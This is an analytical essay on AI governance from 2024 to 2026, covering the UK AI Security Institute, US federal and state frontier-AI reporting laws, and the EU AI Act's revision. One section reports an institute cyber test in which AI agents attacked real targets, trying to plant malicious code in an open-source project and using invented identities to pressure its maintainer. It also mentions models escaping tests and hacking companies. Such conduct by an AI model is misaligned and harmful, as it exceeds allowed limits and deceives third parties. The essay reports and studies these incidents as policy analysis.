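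Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By the autumn of 2025, ministers were avoiding the subject even when asked directly. The low in political attention in 2025 therefore affected the law that might have followed the institute, but the institute still got its money. Leicht's comparison of new institutes with binding rules would predict this pattern.

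### A new department and a test that went wrong

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within days. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government, according to Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI moved there too. Sunak's government had kept the institute's testers apart from the people promoting AI, at least within DSIT, but the testers now shared a department with officials whose success depends on more use of AI.

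The transfer put the institute closer to power but was disruptive. Ball (2026) reported in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that a consultant who worked with the government had said there was no point expecting to get any work done before September or October. Ball worried that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody would be able to grasp it. Nearly two months later, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that some former DSIT staff still did not know where they would work. The institute's place was settled by then, although its website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November.

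Three days after the fact sheet came out, the institute had its worst failure yet. It was testing how well agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol could carry out cyberattacks in a fictional scenario, and some of them attacked real targets. According to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. None of the attacks succeeded, and the institute knew of no harm outside the test.

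The testers had made this possible. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that they deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most the models could do. Out-Law reported that they also never told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Earlier that month, models from the same two companies had escaped internal tests and attacked outsiders, so a public body set up to study loss of control should have been especially careful about giving agents open internet access.

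People disagreed over whom to blame. The summary below Dunton's headline said the models "went rogue", and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also emphasised the agents' behaviour. The software developer Willison (2026) was harsher on the testers, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. An article in the Shepparton News, an Australian paper, complained of lax safeguards around agent testing in general.

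The accident seems to have done the institute little damage, although Pierson's account of *Challenger* suggests that such a visible failure can do an agency lasting harm. The institute stopped the tests once it found the problem and published a 35-page technical report about a week after they ended. In a follow-up study in October, its researchers replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. That finding is more useful than what the original test was likely to produce. It also supports the case for the institute, since the accident was an example of the risk that the institute exists to investigate.

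It was also lucky. If the malicious code had got into widely used software, ministers would have had to explain why the government had released it, and prompt disclosure would have helped much less.

### More money and new leaders

On 24 October the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the institute, almost twice its existing annual budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the purposes of the money as testing new systems, conducting research and developing technical standards. The statement gave a total for the institute rather than a yearly figure, so the effect on its annual budget depends on how fast it can spend the money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to concern over the testing incidents of recent months, one of which the institute had caused.

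The institute's role also includes work on standards. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced that the institute would publish an initial view of the areas where standards most needed to improve. Voluntary standards fall far short of regulation, but a government that later writes a law will need something for it to refer to. If the law referred to these standards, the institute's judgement would have legal force even if Parliament never gave the institute any powers.

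The institute's leadership was changing at the same time. Jade Leung had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gave the institute's testers direct access to Number 10. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which sets the government's overall AI strategy and shares only a name with the 2023 taskforce. The government had not yet chosen a new AI adviser to the prime minister.

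In June 2026 the institute also had only an interim director, Adam Beaumont. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute, on AI in 2023. A Labour government still trusted him to help run it, whereas Collin Burns had lasted four days in Washington.

### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. De Zoete and Burnikell were highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that, unless something changed, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global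 action* (2026) also quoted their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

In 2023 the institute's founders asked it to prevent surprise and listed AI that builds better AI as something it might track. Three years later its directors reported on such AI in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day he read two passages to a committee of senior MPs, and that afternoon he had the whole letter published. According to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called a "global asset".

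The government was already moving towards the directors' position, so the letter does not by itself explain the change in policy. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. In September he had promised to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, had added to the pressure. The directors, who do not sell AI, still gave the prime minister a public, technical statement that he could quote.

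Burnham's response was mostly international. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on other countries to agree on common guardrails through a proposed Manchester Compact and offered them the institute's expertise. At home, he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but announced no duty to do so. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

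One argument for that order is that the leading developers are mostly American, and a British law that few other countries copied could persuade them to delay releases in Britain or stop sharing models early. But a G20 agreement may take years, and could fail. Meanwhile, the institute that warned of AI outrunning control needs developers' permission to examine their models. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", so the government has not ruled out a law, but seeking an agreement first gives it a reason to wait.

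| Indicator | End of 2023 | End of 2025, during the low | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision, no commitment to legal powers | Executive decision |
| Budget | £100 million for the taskforce, conditional promise to 2030 | £240 million pledged in June | £66 million a year, with £120 million extra to come |
| Staff and leadership | The taskforce's researchers, no chief executive yet | A growing technical team | More than 100 technical staff, two directors |
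| Mandate | Misuse, harm to society, safeguards and loss of control | Bias dropped, crime added | Work on technical standards added |
| Published output | Plans for testing | Self-replication tests and the trends report | An account of its own failed test, a joint report on Kimi K3, the letter |
| Use by decision-makers | Companies had pledged access | Voluntary testing before release | The prime minister quotes its findings |

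### Why it lasted, and how exposed it is

British ministers have tended to close agencies that earlier ministers founded, so the institute was at some risk in July 2024 and again two years later. In his first week, Burnham abolished DSIT and scrapped the digital identity scheme started by Starmer, a member of his own party, using the money for a tax cut on electricity bills. Yet the institute, which the Conservatives had founded, got a better place in government.

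The institute lasted partly because it was never identified with one party. The American institute began as part of Biden's AI policy, which Trump had promised to undo, whereas Labour did not object to what Sunak had built and wanted to go further. Britain's budget process also helped. A government with a majority can set a budget for several years and expect Parliament to approve it, so the institute did not have to win new support every year. It had also become useful to officials outside its own department. Kyle's letter listed the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office among its partners, all of them far more powerful in Whitehall than a directorate of researchers. Nobody tried to close the institute, so it is unknown whether these partners would have defended it.

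The lack of legal powers probably helped too, because it left developers with little reason to lobby against the institute. If ministers had given it the power in 2025 to block a release, it would have gained serious opponents when the fewest politicians were paying attention. In October, an article by Taylor (2026) for Parliament's *The House* magazine, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

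The institute has survived indifference and a change of party, but it has not yet faced a prime minister who wanted to get rid of it. Such a prime minister could break it up without legislation, as Burnham did with DSIT through a fact sheet, and the institute is part of the prime minister's own department. An act of Parliament establishing the institute would protect it less than a statute would in the United States, because a British government with a majority can usually repeal laws it dislikes. But ministers would have to find parliamentary time and defend the closure in public, which is often enough to make them leave a small body alone.

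The institute may be more likely to be stopped from publishing than to be closed. The prime minister published the November letter, but he could have withheld it, and the directors would have had no legal right to release it. In 2026 officials in Washington told their testers to stop publishing, while the British prime minister told his to publish. The British institute ended the year in much better condition, but politicians made the decision in both countries.

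## US reporting duties: a revoked federal order and the state laws that followed

Neither the American nor the British institute can require developers to give it information. The American government had that power for just under fifteen months under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required companies building the largest models to report to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and three states have since put similar duties into law. These laws apply to much the same companies and models as the order did, so comparing them with it is the best case for judging how much the legal form of an AI institution matters.

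### What the 2023 order required

Most of Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. The main exception was Section 4.2, which required the commerce secretary to collect reports from any company that was developing, or showed that it intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security or public health.

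A president needs authority from Congress to demand information from private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and survey companies about what they can produce. Republicans and business groups complained that the act was never meant for supervising software. Wilfully ignoring a survey was punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so the fine alone would not have deterred a company spending $100 million on training.

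The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications). Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest public model when Biden signed the order, at about a fifth of that. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold, 10²³, because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cut-off was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, but real training runs take longer because the chips never all work at full speed.

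A developer above the threshold had to report its training plans and how it protected them from spies and hackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), how it guarded them, and the results of its own safety tests. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows how much it will use before training begins, so the government could learn about a model months before it existed and anyone could test what it could do.

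In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, companies would say whether they expected to cross one of the thresholds within six months, and those that did would have thirty days to answer detailed questions. The department thought the rule would affect at most fifteen companies. It took comments until October and had not finished the rule when Trump won the election.

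### Why nobody saved it

In an October 2024 fact sheet (archived by the American Presidency Project), the White House announced that developers had told the Commerce Department about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The fact sheet did not name the companies or describe the results. By most outside estimates, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after the order was revoked. Much of what the government received was therefore probably about plans and clusters, and there is no public evidence that any official acted on it.

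The revocation was expected, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024. Developers had half a year to defend the reporting duty, but no large developer is known to have campaigned for it. The department that ran the scheme got new political leaders and could hardly lobby against its own president.

The US institute survived the same change of government, although its legal basis was no firmer. Developers benefited from the institute's tests, partly because they could cite them when accused of assessing the safety of their own models, but they gained nothing from answering a survey. The reports were also confidential, so no journalist, academic or customer had used one, and nobody outside the government would notice when they stopped. Closing the institute would have required a decision by the new administration, whereas the reporting duty ended with the rest of the order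 unless somebody made a case for keeping it.

A finished rule would have been harder to undo. Agencies usually have to repeal a regulation through the same public procedure they used to make it, even if the president revokes the order behind it. But Congress can quickly overturn rules from the last months of an outgoing administration with simple majorities, which Republicans had in January 2025. To be reasonably safe from this, the Commerce Department would have had to finish its rule by about the summer of 2024, but it had not yet published a proposal by then.

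### The pact of September 2026

For the next twenty months, developers had no general federal duty to report on their models. In the summer of 2026, models broke into other companies' systems. Then, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

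Each company promised four layers of checks. It will monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and will try to keep them from hacking anything. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that these controls work. An independent board committee will receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed.

On paper, the accord is stricter than Biden's order, which required no controls or audits. But the order sent the information to the government, while the accord sends it to the company's own directors. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, when reporters asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to carry out the accord, has no legal power to conduct inspections,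 so for now monitoring is limited to what the companies choose to disclose.

The signatories do not agree on what the document is for. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the document only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Its text allows for later laws, so it could lead to a statute or serve as a reason not to pass one.

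Earlier that day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was at immediate risk. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, did so. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Cruz thought the bill gave the board too much authority and that he wanted any federal standard to also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

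### California's second attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose breach of these duties led to deaths or serious damage.

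OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic won amendments, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost when a smaller model in a risky setting might be just as dangerous.

Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, that outsiders be able to check companies' claims and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around these ideas. He dropped the vetoed bill's new liability for harm and its shutdown requirement, and gave up outside audits during the bargaining. Anthropic endorsed the result, and Newsom signed it exactly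 a year after the veto.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold from Biden's order, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. With every new model, developers must publish a report on its intended uses and the risks they assessed. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Employees who warn of catastrophic risks are protected from retaliation, and large developers must let them report their concerns anonymously inside the company.

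### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law. The agreed version dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

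Illinois passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and its governor signed it in July. Starting in 2028, it requires the outside audits that Wiener had given up. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits every year.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | From early 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
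| **Notice of training plans** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Published safety framework** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for serious incidents** | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Top fine** | $10,000 | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

State laws replaced most of the reporting duties in the revoked federal order and added considerably to them, but they don't require companies to give notice before training a model. No American government, state or federal, has a legal right to know that a company is about to train a model ten times larger than its last one. Trump's June 2026 order offers companies a voluntary way to show the federal government a finished model before release.

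The California and New York laws both passed when national politicians' attention to AI risk was lowest, and the stronger SB 1047 had failed before this low period began. The idea of an attention window predicts the opposite. Part of the explanation is that attention fell mainly in Washington. Wiener and RAISE Act author Alex Bores had made AI safety a personal cause and stayed in office, and the federal retreat gave them a better argument for state action.

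*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing safety policies since 2023, before any statute required it. Leicht had warned that binding rules attract organised opposition, and these rules passed because they asked for little that the leading companies had not already promised. Still, while a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, in California it must now publish the change and its reasons.

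### What SB 53 has produced so far

Large developers published frameworks for SB 53 around the time it took effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving for any model with that rating, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which this one could not.

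California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, and does not appear to have announced a penalty under the act since. Still, nobody outside the government could have made such a complaint under Biden's order, because nobody else saw the reports. A public framework gives watchdogs and journalists commitments to hold a company to and a reason to defend the law. But if OpenAI's reading stands, companies will also learn to word their frameworks so that nobody can prove a violation.

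It is harder to tell whether the incident reports work. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its emergency office will not publish its first yearly summary until 2027. The definition of an incident may also be too narrow. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the three state laws with a federal draft, most kinds of critical safety incident under the state laws require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. An exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models injured nobody when they escaped their tests and hacked other companies in July 2026. Unless the models deceived their developers in this way, a lawyer could argue that California did not require these incidents to be reported.

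The other two laws have produced no evidence yet, since neither takes effect until January 2027.

### Attempts to override the states

The main threat to these state laws has been preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same subject. The first serious attempt came in May 2025, before SB 53 passed, when the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did online child safety groups. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

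Trump then asked Congress to block state AI laws through the yearly defence bill. Republican leaders left the block out that December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also reported that Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by the AI industry, planned to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress. Such spending can discourage legislators in other states from regulating AI, even if no law changes.

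Within days of losing in Congress, Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws. The order, dated 11 December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, asked the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some of those states' federal broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. A president cannot repeal a state statute the way he can revoke a predecessor's order, and no court appears to have blocked any of the three frontier laws.

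The administration has continued to press Congress. In March 2026 it published a legislative framework that would stop states from regulating AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. The framework was much narrower than the ten-year ban, and the bills that followed were narrower still.

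In early June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Both also want to put the US institute into law. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulated how companies develop AI models. In return, it would have made most of the states' duties federal law, and large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months.

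Few people were satisfied with the trade. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal design so far but thought Congress should not pass it. It wanted a similar bill that overrode less state law and gave the federal government more power. Development and use were also hard to separate in practice. A state rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but one that required them to change how they train the model might not have.

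Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party. It drops their earlier general ban on regulating development but would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, and gives no expiry date for the clause.

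The federal duties would in several ways be stronger than the ones they displaced. Any loss of control over a model would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The biggest developers would have to give licensed assessors access to their unredacted records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days. No state has a similar procedure. Ignoring a suspension order could cost $10 million a day.

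But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to preemption and to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. That lack may matter less than it seems, because the preemption clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, so California's protection for them might survive. But it would be odd if employees could safely report a danger to California while the duty to act on it had moved to the federal level.

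LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to two committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Cruz was still working on a separate bill with Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Like the bill on the US institute, all of these will lapse in January unless they pass first.

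### Why the state laws have lasted

SB 53 and the RAISE Act survived Trump's opposition because they are state statutes. He disliked them at least as much as he disliked Biden's order. He revoked the order with a signature, but he could only threaten lawsuits and withhold money over the state laws. State enforcement matters here as much as the laws being statutes, since the officials who enforce SB 53 work for California and a president can't dismiss them or order them to stop. Trump's own appointees would have been responsible for enforcing a federal statute with the same wording.

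This doesn't show that the laws could survive a hostile state government. Democratic legislatures and governors enacted all three, and no successor who wants to repeal them has yet taken office. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the other two are not yet in force.

Companies' spending on compliance explains less. By Patashnik's standard, the investment is too small to entrench the laws. It consists mostly of documents that the leading developers had already written in some form, and European law requires similar ones. Companies could also reuse nearly all of it under the FRONTIER Act, which is built on the same frameworks and reports. The investment therefore protects the general model of regulation, but it gives companies no reason to defend California's version and, if anything, a reason to want a single federal one. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus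 in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate talks Cruz was leading.

"Deadlock" describes Congress fairly well in 2026. Trump opposed new regulation, most Democrats opposed preemption without strong federal rules, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in either direction. But Congress was not deadlocked in July 2025, when 99 senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws. They were defending states' right to protect children, consumers and musicians, and frontier safety laws benefited because the ban was broad enough to threaten them too.

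This makes the narrower proposals more dangerous to the safety laws than the ten-year ban was. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to protect minors, to police how people use AI and to enforce their general laws. A Republican governor who fought for child safety in 2025 would lose nothing if it passed. Only a few state legislators, the safety groups and whoever relies on the published frameworks would be left to defend SB 53. That coalition is much smaller and has little influence over Republicans.

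Renewed attention has increased the risk that federal law will preempt the state laws. When federal politicians paid little attention to AI, they had no federal safety standard to replace the state ones, and banning state laws outright looked like a favour to the industry. The incidents of 2026 led to serious federal bills, which gave supporters of preemption a respectable argument.

If the FRONTIER Act became law and the Commerce Department enforced it, developers would report more than they do now, to a government with more power to act. The danger is that Congress would be replacing three sets of state officials with one federal department, which stopped collecting reports in January 2025 on the day the president changed. Obernolte and Trahan partly guarded against this by letting state attorneys general enforce the act. But a new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the secretary,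 would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and license the assessors. An administration that had lost interest in AI risk could let those requirements go out of date, and the act would bar states from writing their own.

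## The EU AI Act: a binding law revised before it fully applied

The European Union already has a binding law of the kind that Obernolte and Trahan want for the United States. Its AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states, and no president or prime minister can revoke it. It has the strongest legal form of any institution that governments have built to address AI risk. But in July 2026 the EU postponed and softened a large part of the Act, days before that part would have taken effect. It left the rules for the most capable models almost unchanged.

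### How general-purpose models got into the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. After ChatGPT exposed this gap, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with self-regulation, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December, about five weeks after the first AI summit.

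Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and in California's law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the law covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Most of the developers with the heavier duties are therefore American or Chinese.

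The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the specifics are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it does by other means.

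### A law that arrives in stages

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages over three years.

| Original date | What was to apply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as manipulative AI, and a duty to train staff | Applied on time, and the EU softened the training duty in 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Applied on time |
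| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Applied on time |
| 2 August 2026 | Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | Applied on time, with four extra months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks |
| 2 August 2026 | Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

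Phasing in the law's duties gives companies time to prepare and officials time to write technical standards. But opponents also know when each burden will arrive, and supporters have to defend the law again before each date. Before a duty takes effect, it has helped nobody and few companies have spent much on complying, so it lacks the investments that entrench a reform in Patashnik's account. Postponing a duty also sounds much milder than repealing it.

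### Stopping the clock

The first loss in the period of low attention was a proposed companion law. In 2022 the Commission had proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI win compensation, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the damage. The Commission listed it for withdrawal in a work programme dated 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance spoke in Paris, saying that governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree. The timing made people suspect American pressure, but many governments had disliked the directive for years. Because the directive had not been adopted, the Commission could withdraw it on its own.

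That June, Sweden's prime minister called for the Act to be paused. In early July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the high-risk requirements and to the duties for general-purpose models that were about to take effect. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause. But four months later, the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk requirements.

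Fading concern about AI risk only partly explains the package. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the Council of the EU (where member governments vote), traces it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness and to a November 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten such packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. There would probably have been pressure to simplify the AI Act even if AI safety had stayed in the news, though the Act might have had more defenders.

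The proposal moved quickly. The Commission announced it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Parliament reports that it had approved its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

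The jump in abstentions came from groups that want very different things from AI policy, and was not a revolt by defenders of the Act. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise, while French liberals and socialists mostly abstained. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements would have applied.

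### What changed and what did not

The delay is sixteen months for stand-alone high-risk systems and twelve for those built into products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, also weakens several requirements. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get AI requirements through its own safety law. The Commission can lift individual requirements for other products if existing laws protect people equally well. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but need not ensure that anyone reaches a particular level.

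The same law adds some protections. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has taken adequate steps to prevent this. It also puts the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large platforms and search engines. For these systems the Office can inspect premises, copy records and fine a company for every day it fails to cooperate.

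The amendments do not change Articles 51 to 55, which define models with systemic risk and list their developers' duties. The law firm Steptoe confirmed that the new law neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models. The change most closely related to those duties concerns the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer make a code generally valid across the EU through a formal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Companies can still rely on a code assessed as adequate.

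### Simplification or erosion?

The argument for calling this simplification is that the system wasn't ready. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and many governments had not set up enforcement authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had named their contact point to the Commission, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Applying the requirements anyway would have led to high legal costs and uneven enforcement between countries. According to the law's preamble, the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

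In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups called the Commission's wider digital package, which also proposed looser data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They had reason to doubt the case for more time, because some of the governments voting for it had caused the delay by missing their own deadlines.

The best evidence of erosion is a clause about systems already on sale. The high-risk requirements cover a system launched before they apply only if its design later changes significantly, so the sixteen-month delay will exempt more systems, some for much longer than sixteen months. The 2026 law makes clear that selling a single unit before the requirements apply is enough. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting them. Software rarely stays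 the same for long, which limits the damage, and public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whatever their age.

Both descriptions are partly right about the high-risk rules. The postponement had a good reason, and some of the cuts remove real duplication, but the exemption goes further than missing standards can justify. Whether the new dates hold will be better evidence of which description is more accurate. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will ask for another extension and can cite this one as a precedent.

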